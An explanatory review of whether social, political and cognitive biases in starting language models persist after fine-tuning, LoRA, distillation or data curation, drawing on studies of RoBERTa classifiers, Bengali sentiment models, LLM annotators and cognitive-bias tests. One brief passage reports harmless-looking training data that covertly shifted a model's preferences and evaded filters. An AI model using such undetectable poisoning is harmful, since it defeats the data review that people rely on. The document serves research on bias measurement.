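# Do the biases of general-purpose language models carry over to custom and fine-tuned research models?

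## What counts as a bias, and how custom models are made

A language model is a computer program that continues text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that have been trained further. Researchers in political science, psychology, history and medicine now use such models to label documents, answer surveys in place of people, imitate writers of another century or sort patients by urgency. Many of these researchers train an existing model further on their own data, connect it to their own documents, or train a new one from scratch. A *custom model* is any model or setup that a researcher adapts or builds for a particular study, and the existing model it is based on, if there is one, is its *starting model*.

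Starting models have biases, many of them well documented, from gender stereotypes to silence on topics that a government censors. Adapting a model to a researcher's own data reduces some of these biases but leaves others, and the data can add new ones, so a custom model is not necessarily neutral. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some background on how custom models are made and what "bias" can mean.

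### How a chat model comes about

*Pretraining* comes first and takes most of the computing. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right token becomes a little more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the data is open to inspection. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it text crawled from the web. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but has had little training in answering questions, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

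*Instruction tuning* trains the base model on example requests with answers, about 2.15 million of them for Olmo 3's chat version. *Preference tuning* then uses pairs of answers to the same request and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Olmo 3's preference tuning used about 260,000 prompts. Olmo 3 then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers and a checking program or another model scored them. Some laboratories train a separate reward model to do the scoring. The result of these stages is a *chat model*.

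Preference data often comes from people judging answers, but a good part of Olmo 3's was made without human ratings. The team took the "better" answer from a large model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and the "worse" one from a model in the same family about a fiftieth of its size. In the instruction data, they replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anyone who builds on Olmo 3 therefore starts with a model already trained on the output of other companies' models.

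According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view, a model gets its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it format and style. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. When asked whether German texts came from a person or an AI, the models answered poorly, and post-training made their answers worse on average, even though simple classifiers could recover the correct answer well from the models' internal states. On another task, judging whether negated statements were true, several base models answered badly although their internal states already separated true from false, and post-training corrected their answers. A change in a model's answers therefore need not mean that the underlying information has changed. Laubrock did not study social or political bias, but a chat model might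 similarly stop expressing an association that it still encodes, and further training might bring it back out.

### What a researcher can change, and what stays

The simplest way to customize a model is with a prompt. The researcher writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and puts them before every input. In *retrieval*, a search program fetches passages from a document collection and adds them to the input so that the model can base its answer on them. Neither method changes the weights, so the model still encodes everything it did before, and only its input is different.

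*Fine-tuning* changes the weights by further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. (Instruction tuning and preference tuning are themselves fine-tuning, done by the laboratory.) Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, holds the original weights fixed and trains a small correction beside them. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, write it this way. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the custom model uses

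W + γAB

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scaling number. The rank r is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers against 16.8 million in W, which is under 1%. B usually starts at zero, so before the first training step the custom model and the starting model are identical.

As expected, a model trained under such a constraint mostly stays closer to its starting point. Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, on programming instructions and then tested its general language understanding. It scored 0.414 after full fine-tuning and 0.509 after LoRA at rank 64. On mathematics, with LoRA at rank 256, the difference almost vanished. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) adds that a poor choice of learning rate and scaling can make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning. These experiments measured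 abilities, not biases. They make it reasonable to guess that a LoRA model also keeps more of its starting model's biases, but knowing that a model was trained with LoRA isn't enough to establish that it did.

In *distillation*, a researcher trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student receives none of the teacher's weights. But most students start as existing models, so a bias in the student can come from its own starting weights or from the teacher's outputs.

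Only training from scratch involves no starting model. This is expensive at full scale. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 high-end graphics processors to train their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which would cost roughly $2.75 million at rental prices. Models that researchers build for a single study are usually much smaller. Training from scratch also doesn't guarantee a balanced model, because the training text has its own leanings. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six training datasets and found 1.66 to about 6.3 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in each.

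### Biased by what standard?

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. They cite American figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. If a model writes "she" for 97% of its fictional speech pathologists, it has no bias relative to the labour statistics but a large bias relative to the rule that a person's sex should not affect the job a model gives them.

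The biases that matter for custom models differ mainly in the standard behind them:

- **Social stereotypes** depart from equal treatment. A sentence mentions a carpenter and a nurse, the grammar leaves it open which of them a pronoun refers to, and the model picks the carpenter for "he" and the nurse for "she".
- **Cognitive biases** depart from logic or consistent choice. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give the example of a model that prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".
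- **Political and moral leanings** depart from a survey result or from the middle of some scale, as when a model sides with tenants in every dispute with a landlord, or always ranks fairness above loyalty.
- **Refusals and state censorship** depart from the historical record, or from the model's own conduct on comparable questions. A model might discuss protests in Paris at length and decline to discuss Tiananmen Square in 1989.
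- **Present-day assumptions about the past** depart from a period's own views. Told to write as an English shopkeeper of 1850, a model takes votes for women for granted.

The shopkeeper example shows how badly the standards can conflict, even when nobody has made a mistake. A historian who wants the shopkeeper's real opinions needs the model to express views that a test of equal treatment would mark as failures, so a model that passes the test is useless to the historian.

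Political bias is also hard to define because nobody can say what counts as neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that the moderate position between left and right is itself a political position, and that taking no position favours whichever side is stronger. They discuss refusing to answer as one way to approximate neutrality, but a model that refuses on only one side is biased overall. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, had three judge models score the political content of chat models' answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left), and seven of the eight chat models they tested came out left of centre. They also gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, which scored +15.5. If that score were treated as neutral, a model that scored 12 would lean right instead of left. The seven models averaged between about 25 and 39,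 so they would still lean left, though the lowest by only about nine points.

Ceron and colleagues use the word "stances" instead of "bias" because readers tend to take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting. "Bias" is still a usable term if the writer names the standard for judging it. Without a named standard, nobody can check a claim such as "Our model is neutral".

### Where a custom model's bias comes from

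An *inherited bias* comes from the starting model's weights. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), a study of image models, found that biases from pretraining tended to survive fine-tuning, even when the new data did not contain them.

An *imported bias* enters through training data, labels or documents. If the people who labelled a set of online comments were quick to call one dialect rude, a classifier trained on their labels will be too. Such a bias can be hard to see in the data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes harmless-looking training examples that increased how often a model chose the panda as its favourite from 13.4% to 30%. Keyword and semantic filters could not tell these examples from ordinary data.

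Fine-tuning can also produce a new bias, one that the starting model barely shows and that the training data does not contain when judged by the norms of its own subject. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small chat models on 1,000 questions and answers from areas such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal practice. They then asked the models about people, in workplaces and other settings. According to a judge model, 0.6–3.4% of answers failed on gender equality before fine-tuning, and 29.2–51.1% failed afterwards. Fine-tuning the same models on data about privacy or physical safety left the rate between 0.9% and 5.3%, so the increase came from the content of the breeding data, not from fine-tuning itself. Scores on general safety benchmarks hardly changed.

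This bias arose when the model carried selection by sex over from questions where it is appropriate to questions where it isn't. One could call the bias imported, since the training data includes selection by sex, but a reviewer who read all 1,000 examples would have found nothing wrong with them. Bakman and colleagues had already removed the few that a judge model objected to. Their explanation is that the starting models already represented the two kinds of question in similar ways, so training that shifted one also shifted the other.

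### Pattern and size

Suppose a test measures how many percentage points more often a model picks each occupation when the pronoun is "he" than when it is "she". The numbers below are invented.

| | Starting model | Custom model A | Custom model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | +40 | +22 | +20 |
| Lawyer | +20 | +8 | −40 |
| Editor | −20 | −12 | +40 |
| Nurse | −40 | −18 | −20 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 30 | 15 | 30 |
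| Correlation with the starting model | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |

Model A has half the bias of its starting model, in almost the same pattern, with carpenters still leaning furthest towards men and nurses furthest towards women. Model B has as much bias as the starting model, but in an unrelated pattern. The averages have to ignore the sign, because with signs all three columns average zero and every model looks fair. One paper could report that "the bias carries over" and another that "fine-tuning halved the bias", and both could be describing model A. The correlation between a model's biases and those of its starting model bears on where the biases came from, and their size bears on how much damage they can do.

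Real models behave like a milder version of A. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues ran such a test on two base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For Mistral 7B, the average size of the bias fell from 40.87 to 34.06, about a sixth, with a correlation of 0.99. For Falcon 40B, it fell from 30.93 to 29.46, with a correlation of 0.98. They also found high correlations for gender when they changed only the prompt. They rightly claim only correlation, not cause. A high correlation is consistent with inheritance but doesn't prove it, because two models with no common history, both trained on web text, would probably both link nurses with women.

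### A fair comparison

To find out how customising changed a model's bias, a researcher needs to compare the custom model's score with the starting model's score on the same test, using the same prompts and scoring. Sivakumar and colleagues trace part of a long disagreement in the earlier literature to studies that measured bias one way before fine-tuning and another way after it. The starting model must be the one the researcher fine-tuned. If that was a chat model, a comparison with the base model would mix the effects of the researcher's changes with those of the changes the laboratory made to turn the base model into a chat model.

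One training run is often not enough either. Fine-tuning involves chance, mostly in the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed determines the random choices. Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned classifiers for toxic comments, changing only the seed. For one model, accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 while the measure of unfairness between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found the same pattern in a speech recogniser built on a language model. Across six seeds, its error rate on familiar audio varied by only 0.04 percentage points, so every run looked fine by that measure. On Black speakers, the group it served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 points. The usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Most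 of the seed's influence disappeared when the training data was about twice as large and more varied.

Some measures are more stable. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures bias as a shift in a model's internal states from those of the unmodified starting model, and the standard deviation of that shift over three seeds was only 0.003. But a researcher has to run the training more than once to know whether a measure is stable.

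Results from one custom model do not transfer well to another, even when both were fine-tuned from the same model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of one Qwen3 model and 92 of one Gemma 3 model with their starting models, on several categories of bad behaviour. In many categories, the spread between versions was larger than their average shift from the starting model, and some versions behaved better than the starting model and others worse.

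## Text classifiers fine-tuned from a biased model

A text classifier sorts documents into categories or scores them, for example as toxic or harmless. From about 2018, researchers often built one by fine-tuning a small language model similar to BERT, which Google released that year. These models are pretrained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. To turn one into a classifier, a researcher adds a new output layer and trains the model on labelled examples. RoBERTa-base, a well-known model of this type, has 125 million weights, while chat models usually have billions. Much of the early argument over inherited bias was about these small models, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

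### The bias transfer hypothesis

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name *bias transfer hypothesis* to the claim that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining reappear as harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If the claim is right, removing the stereotypes from one popular starting model would make every classifier built from it fairer; otherwise, work to reduce bias should focus on the fine-tuning data.

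They tested the claim on RoBERTa-base with two tasks. In the first, a classifier predicted people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The dataset held over 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. They measured bias for each occupation by dividing the classifier's success rate on biographies that had used "she" by its rate on those that had used "he". Surgeons, for instance, were 1.3 times as likely to get the right label if their biography had used "he". In the second task, a classifier had to find the toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here bias meant wrongly flagging harmless comments that mention a particular group, such as gay or Muslim people, more often than harmless comments in general.

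Steed and colleagues measured the starting model's bias separately, using sentences with gaps. For occupations, they compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences like "___ is a nurse", after correcting for how probable each pronoun was with the occupation hidden. For toxicity, they used the model to complete sentences about each group and a sentiment classifier to score how negative the completions were.

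Then they altered the starting model before fine-tuning. In one version they replaced all its weights with random numbers, which amounts to skipping pretraining. In others they added random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. For the occupation task they also applied SentDebias, a method that finds the directions v₁, …, vₖ along which embeddings differ by gender, and replaces each embedding h with

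h − γ(⟨h, v₁⟩v₁ + … + ⟨h, vₖ⟩vₖ)

At the standard setting, γ = 1, this removes the part of h that lies along those directions. Steed and colleagues raised γ as high as 50.

Separately, they altered the fine-tuning data by dropping biographies until each occupation had equal numbers with "she" and "he", and by deleting comments that mentioned the groups. The table gives the correlation between the biases of each classifier fine-tuned on altered data and those of the ordinary one, so a value near 1 means the pattern of bias barely changed.

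| Alteration | Occupations | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise in the embeddings | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise in the embeddings | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.96 | – |
| Equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies | 0.94 | – |
| No comments mentioning the groups | – | 0.93 |
| Random weights and no comments mentioning the groups | – | 0.09 |

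The classifier that started from random weights, which contain no stereotypes, favoured men and women in nearly the same occupations as the pretrained one. For that task, the fine-tuning data alone was enough to produce the pattern. The toxicity result is less clear. Skipping pretraining or adding noise modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay". The classifier without pretraining was also much less accurate (67.4% against 94.3%), so its mistakes are a poor guide to those of a working classifier.

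Even so, in the unaltered model, the starting model's bias did correlate with the classifier's: 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. That could be inheritance, or biographies and web text could simply both reflect a society in which most surgeons are men. To separate the two explanations, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression for each task. For occupations it was

log(success ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (starting model's bias) + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies in the data) + adjustments for the test sentence and the version of the model

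A 0.3 drop in the starting model's bias, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, was associated with only a 0.5% rise in the success ratio. The ratio was 6.5% higher when an occupation's share of "she" biographies was ten percentage points higher. In unaltered RoBERTa, the starting model's bias alone explained about 3% of the variation in the classifier's bias, while the starting model's bias and the share of "she" biographies together explained 50%.

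The starting model mattered more in the toxicity task. A one-standard-deviation increase in its negativity towards a group was associated with 3.7% more false alarms. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning the group was associated with 6.3% more false alarms.

The regression probably understates the starting model's importance. Fill-in-the-blank sentences measure a model's bias only roughly, while the "she" biographies can be counted exactly, and a regression tends to underestimate the effect of a cause that is measured roughly. The random-weights experiment is better evidence that the fine-tuning data alone can produce the bias, because it doesn't rely on measuring the starting model's bias.

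Balancing the fine-tuning data to include equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies hardly changed the pattern of bias. Steed and colleagues point out that removing biographies changes the counts but not the sentences in those that remain, so a classifier can still learn from how people write about women surgeons. Deleting every comment that mentioned the groups also had almost no effect when the model had been pretrained. Their classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and they suspect that RoBERTa had learned the association from insults on the web. The deletion broke the pattern only when the model had not been pretrained, and even then a few comments containing a term like "gay" were enough to restore the same bias.

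So for toxicity, pretraining and the fine-tuning data could each supply the bias, and removing one source left the other in place. The headline result, that cleaning the starting model had little effect, therefore doesn't mean the starting model was harmless.

### Debiasing that lasted

A year earlier, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) had reported in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that debiasing a starting model does help with later tasks. They also used RoBERTa-base, but debiased it differently. First they fine-tuned the model on one task while also training it to avoid a particular bias. Then they replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on another dataset with no further debiasing.

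For hate speech, the first stage penalised the classifier for relying on words that name a group, such as "Muslim". Let φ(w, x) be the change in the classifier's prediction when such a word w is deleted from a text x. Training minimised the usual error plus α times the sum of the squared φ(w, x). For dialect and gender, Jin and colleagues mostly used a second network, trained to predict the dialect or gender from the model's internal states, and trained the model to make those predictions fail.

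One hate speech dataset came from the social network Gab and the other from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Each served as the first training task for classifiers later fine-tuned on the other. The classifiers were then tested on 77,000 template sentences and scored by adding up how far each group's false alarm rate was from the overall rate, so a lower score is fairer.

| | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
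|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| First task without debiasing, then the final task | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| First task with debiasing, then the final task | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Debiasing during the final task itself | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Starting from the debiased model cut unfairness by about 40% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But most of that reduction also appears in the second row, where the model had extra training on hate speech but no debiasing. Debiasing itself accounted for less than two points of the reduction in each column, and on Gab the results varied by 3.3 points between runs. The evidence is firmer when each stage used half of the Gab dataset. In that test, the score was 17.7 without debiasing in the first stage and 10.0 with it.

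Debiasing a model on a first task, before fine-tuning it on the final one, produced a small but apparently real gain on dialect. Jin and colleagues took a collection of tweets in African American English, treated them all as harmless, and measured the share that the classifier labeled harmless. That share was 78.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 79.0% after a first task without debiasing, and 81.2% after a first task with debiasing. Debiasing directly on the final task gave only 76.6% or 77.5%, depending on the method. In pronoun resolution, the first task increased gender bias, and debiasing reversed only part of the increase. The accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 10.5 after a first task without debiasing, and 9.3 after a first task with debiasing.

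### How the measures could produce the disagreement

The two papers debiased the starting model in different ways. Steed and colleagues used SentDebias, which changes how a model represents words, and checked its effect by looking at pronoun probabilities. Jin and colleagues trained the model to stop making a particular kind of mistake, then checked whether it made that kind of mistake on the next dataset, so it isn't surprising that their debiasing lasted better. Because Jin's debiasing was itself a round of fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues read the earlier result as support for their view that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

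A more general problem is that studies measure bias differently before and after fine-tuning. A model may assign "she" three times the probability of "he" before "is a nurse", but that ratio doesn't measure how often a classifier built from the model will fail to recognise a male nurse. A weak correlation between the two measures could mean that the bias didn't transfer or that one of the tests was bad. The tests on starting models involve many arbitrary choices. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) names three: the words that stand for each group, the sentences around them, and the way the researcher extracts a word's representation from the model.

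In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared bias scores for 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, before and after the models were used for classification or text generation. Most of the correlations between the earlier and later scores were weak, and some were negative. One test of the starting models measured how closely they associated each group's words with pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the later tests measured toxicity. When Cao and colleagues used toxic and non-toxic words in the first test instead, its correlation with gender bias in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Other corrections had much smaller effects. Comparing the same racial groups in both tests moved one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19, which could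 easily be chance.

Mismatched measures can therefore explain many of the early reports that bias doesn't transfer, but not the random-weights result, because any sensible test would find no stereotypes in random weights. The evidence on newer models is still mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some studies of fine-tuned models still find weak links between a starting model's bias and later behaviour, while studies of prompting and of tasks such as summarising find stronger ones. Prompted models provide the most direct challenge to the idea that bias doesn't transfer.

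### Nineteen Bengali datasets and two starting models

To find out whether the data or the starting model matters more, researchers can also fine-tune every starting model on every dataset. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, did this for Bengali sentiment analysis, which scores a text as positive or negative. They fine-tuned two BERT-type models, the multilingual mBERT and the Bengali-language BanglaBERT, on each of 19 public datasets, producing 38 classifiers.

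The tests used pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity they mention or imply. For example, Bengali has two common words for water, *pani* in Bangladesh and *jol* in India. One classifier scored the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" 0.98 out of 1 with *pani* and 0.11 with *jol*. Of all the classifiers, 61% scored male identities higher and 24% scored female identities higher. Likewise, 61% favoured Muslim identities and 24% Hindu ones, while 50% favoured Bangladeshi identities and 26% Indian ones.

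Sorting the 19 datasets by what happened when Das and colleagues changed the starting model gives these counts:

| | Gender | Religion | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the same direction with both starting models | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Bias in opposite directions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No consistent bias with at least one starting model | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Changing the dataset could also reverse the direction of gender bias. With mBERT, 12 datasets produced a classifier that favoured men and five produced one that favoured women. Classifiers trained on two randomly chosen datasets would favour opposite genders about 35% of the time with mBERT and 26% with BanglaBERT. Changing the starting model reversed the direction for four of the 19 datasets (21%). These results suggest that the dataset has somewhat more influence on the direction than the starting model, but the model also matters, and a dataset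 that looks fair with one model may not be fair with another.

These counts are limited evidence. Das and colleagues tested one classifier per combination, so chance in training may account for some of the reversals. They also didn't measure the biases of mBERT and BanglaBERT before fine-tuning, so the results show that the starting model had an influence, but not that the classifiers inherited a particular bias from it. The choice of measure matters here too. With one of the datasets, the two starting models led to classifiers with opposite nationality biases when judged by average scores, but both classifiers favoured Bangladeshis when judged by how many sentences they called positive.

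Das and colleagues also asked the datasets' developers about their gender, religion and nationality, and found no significant relationship between their answers and the direction of the classifiers' biases. But they had answers for only 12 datasets, mostly from Bangladeshi Muslim men, so the test could only have detected a very strong relationship. The developers also didn't necessarily label the data themselves.

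### Party names and chat models as annotators

Political scientists use classifiers to study, for example, how parties write about immigration. People used to label all the training examples, or the whole collection if it was small enough, but chat models now do some of this work. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested whether a party's name affects the labels. They repeated an experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, who had asked ten human coders to judge 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. A statement might begin "We stand for" or "We Greens stand for", with the rest unchanged. The human coders judged statements more positively when they named the Greens and more negatively when they named the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties made no difference.

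Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with each party's name and without any party name. The Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. Unlike the human coders, the chat models also responded to the names of the centrist parties. The centre-left Social Democrats' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 6.7 points. The centre-right People's Party's name had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between statements.

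That adjustment also affects the comparison with people. The Greens' name had an effect of 22 points on human coders and about 46 points on the chat models when both were estimated with the same statistical model. The 13.9-point figure comes from a more conservative model without the adjustment, so it isn't comparable with the human figure. Agreement with the human coders also varied with the party named. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.68 on statements with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 on those with the Freedom Party's.

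Whether this counts as bias depends on what the labels are for. If a vague sentence about "a modern and objective immigration policy" comes from the Freedom Party, a reader who knows Austrian politics has good reason to expect restrictions, and Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that such context can improve a label. But a researcher studying whether the Freedom Party has softened its language needs labels based on that language. If the labels depend partly on the party's name, the results will partly reflect the annotator's existing associations with the party. A classifier trained on such labels could well learn the same associations, even if the model it was fine-tuned from had no information about Austrian parties.

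### A Polish classifier and its annotators

Human labels can have the same effect. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, examined an emotion classifier that their own laboratory had built from a Polish version of RoBERTa. Twenty psychology students who knew Polish politics well had rated 10,000 social media texts, most of them political, with five students rating each text. Their task was to rate the emotion they read in each text, from negative to positive. The classifier's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.87, a good result by the usual standards.

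Plisiecki and colleagues then gave the model only the names of 24 well-known politicians. A name on its own expresses no emotion, so the scores should have been about equal, but they ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Politicians from Zjednoczona Prawica, the right-wing coalition then in government, tended to score lowest. Those from Koalicja Obywatelska, the main opposition group, averaged 5.8 points higher after an adjustment for gender. Public trust in the politicians explained little of this.

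To find the source, they removed the 459 texts that mentioned these politicians, under 6% of the training data, and trained the classifier again. The gap between the two groups fell from 5.8 points to 1.6. The share of the variation in scores that party and gender together explained fell too:

| Input | Original classifier | After removing the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 66.5% | 42.1% |
| Name in a neutral sentence | 52.0% | 22.4% |
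| Name in a political sentence | 66.2% | 10.4% |

With only 22 politicians and five explanatory variables, the regression would produce about 24% by chance alone. The results therefore showed no sign of remaining party bias in sentences, and only weak evidence of it for bare names.

Plisiecki and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the original bias to the annotators. They think annotators rated a text a little lower when it mentioned a politician they disliked, and that the classifier, trained on similar texts with and without the name, learned to treat the name itself as negative. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. Removing a text removes both its wording and its rating, so the bias could also have come from the wording if Polish social media was harsher about the government. The researchers argue against this because the average rating of the texts about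 a politician explained little of the classifier's bias. But those ratings reflect both the annotators' prejudices and the tone of the texts, so the weak relationship is evidence against both explanations. Ratings of the same 459 texts by a second group with different politics would distinguish between the two.

The annotators' beliefs are also uncertain. Fifteen of the 20 answered two questions about their politics. All 15 supported the freedom of gay men and lesbians to live as they wish, but they were divided on reducing income differences. Dislike of the government fits the ratings better than left-wing views do. Every opposition party scored above the governing coalition, including the far-right Konfederacja, which should have scored badly if progressive views had driven the ratings.

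Removing texts worked better here than it had for Steed and colleagues, whose classifier still treated "gay" as toxic after they removed every comment containing the word. A likely reason is that RoBERTa's pretraining data often used "gay" as an insult, while the Polish starting model had no comparably strong association with most of the politicians. Plisiecki and colleagues don't recommend the method as a general solution, partly because nobody can list every name and idea that annotators have feelings about.

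A purpose-built classifier can therefore be biased even if its starting model is not. The usual accuracy check won't reveal this, because the same annotators rated the test examples, and a classifier is marked correct when it reproduces their prejudices. The problem can arise wherever human judgements are used as the correct answers, including the urgency levels nurses assign to hospital patients. A politically balanced team of annotators would help if the researcher knew in advance which differences between people mattered. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest checking results against a sentiment dictionary, a fixed list of words with emotion scores. Such a list is much less accurate than a trained classifier, but a researcher can read it and correct any entry that looks biased.

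## Swapping training data between two models to locate cognitive biases

Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each starting model on each dataset, much as Das and colleagues did for Bengali, but they used larger models that answer questions and ran every combination three times instead of once. They measured cognitive biases and concluded that these come mainly from pretraining, while fine-tuning data only adjusts them. If so, a model fine-tuned on carefully chosen data will still have many of the starting model's errors of judgement.

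Their earlier paper, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning introduced cognitive biases or strengthened existing ones. The comparison couldn't show whether this came from human errors of judgement in the instruction data or from tuning bringing out a tendency the base model already had. The researchers also scored the base models by the probability of each possible answer and the tuned models by the text they wrote, which could account for part of the difference.

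### Scoring a cognitive bias

Anchoring is the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. To test for it, the researchers tell a model that it is a quality assurance manager deciding how much testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. The control prompt asks, "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, and then asks the same question. The model picks from 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. If a₁ is its answer to the control prompt and a₂ its answer to the treatment prompt, the score in its simplest form is

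k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. Scores run from −1 to 1. For a bias that should raise the answer, k is −1, and a model that moves from 50% to 70% scores 20/70, or about 0.29. Because the formula divides by the larger answer, the same ten-point shift counts for more at the bottom of the scale: 0.5 from 10% to 20%, but 0.11 from 80% to 90%.

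Thirty of the 32 biases come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Malberg and colleagues wrote a template for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management scenarios, with five versions of each, giving 1,000 pairs of prompts per bias. A program that answers at random averages about zero, while the 20 models they tested averaged 0.39 on anchoring.

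The other two tests come from *Instructed to Bias* and compare percentages. One measures the certainty effect, a preference for a sure thing over a gamble that is worth more on average. The treatment offers $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The control offers a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. The score is the percentage of treatment questions on which the model picks the $3,000 option, minus the same percentage for the control. The other measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The score is how much more often a model accepts valid arguments with believable conclusions about real things than valid arguments about invented things such as "zint".

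### Two starting models and two datasets

The starting models were OLMo-7B, an ancestor of Olmo 3, and Google's T5-11B. Each already had a well-known instruction-tuned version. The Allen Institute had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of mostly conversations, and Google had tuned T5 on Flan, which turns more than 1,000 language tasks into single questions with answers. Itzhak and colleagues chose this pair because the two tuned models had opposite scores on the certainty effect and belief bias.

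They then fine-tuned both starting models on both datasets, using three random seeds for each combination, producing 12 models. To save computing time, they used LoRA at a high rank and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the models trained on their original data still achieved at least 85% of the original tuned models' gain. If the fine-tuning data determines the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar biases, whereas if the starting model determines them, the similarity should be between models built from the same starting model.

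To measure resemblance, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space, divided the points into two groups, and calculated a silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. The silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all the models. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups, near 0 for groups that overlap, and negative when models sit closer to the other group than to their own.

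| How the models were grouped | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores | Average distance within groups, 32 scores | Average distance between groups, 32 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By starting model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

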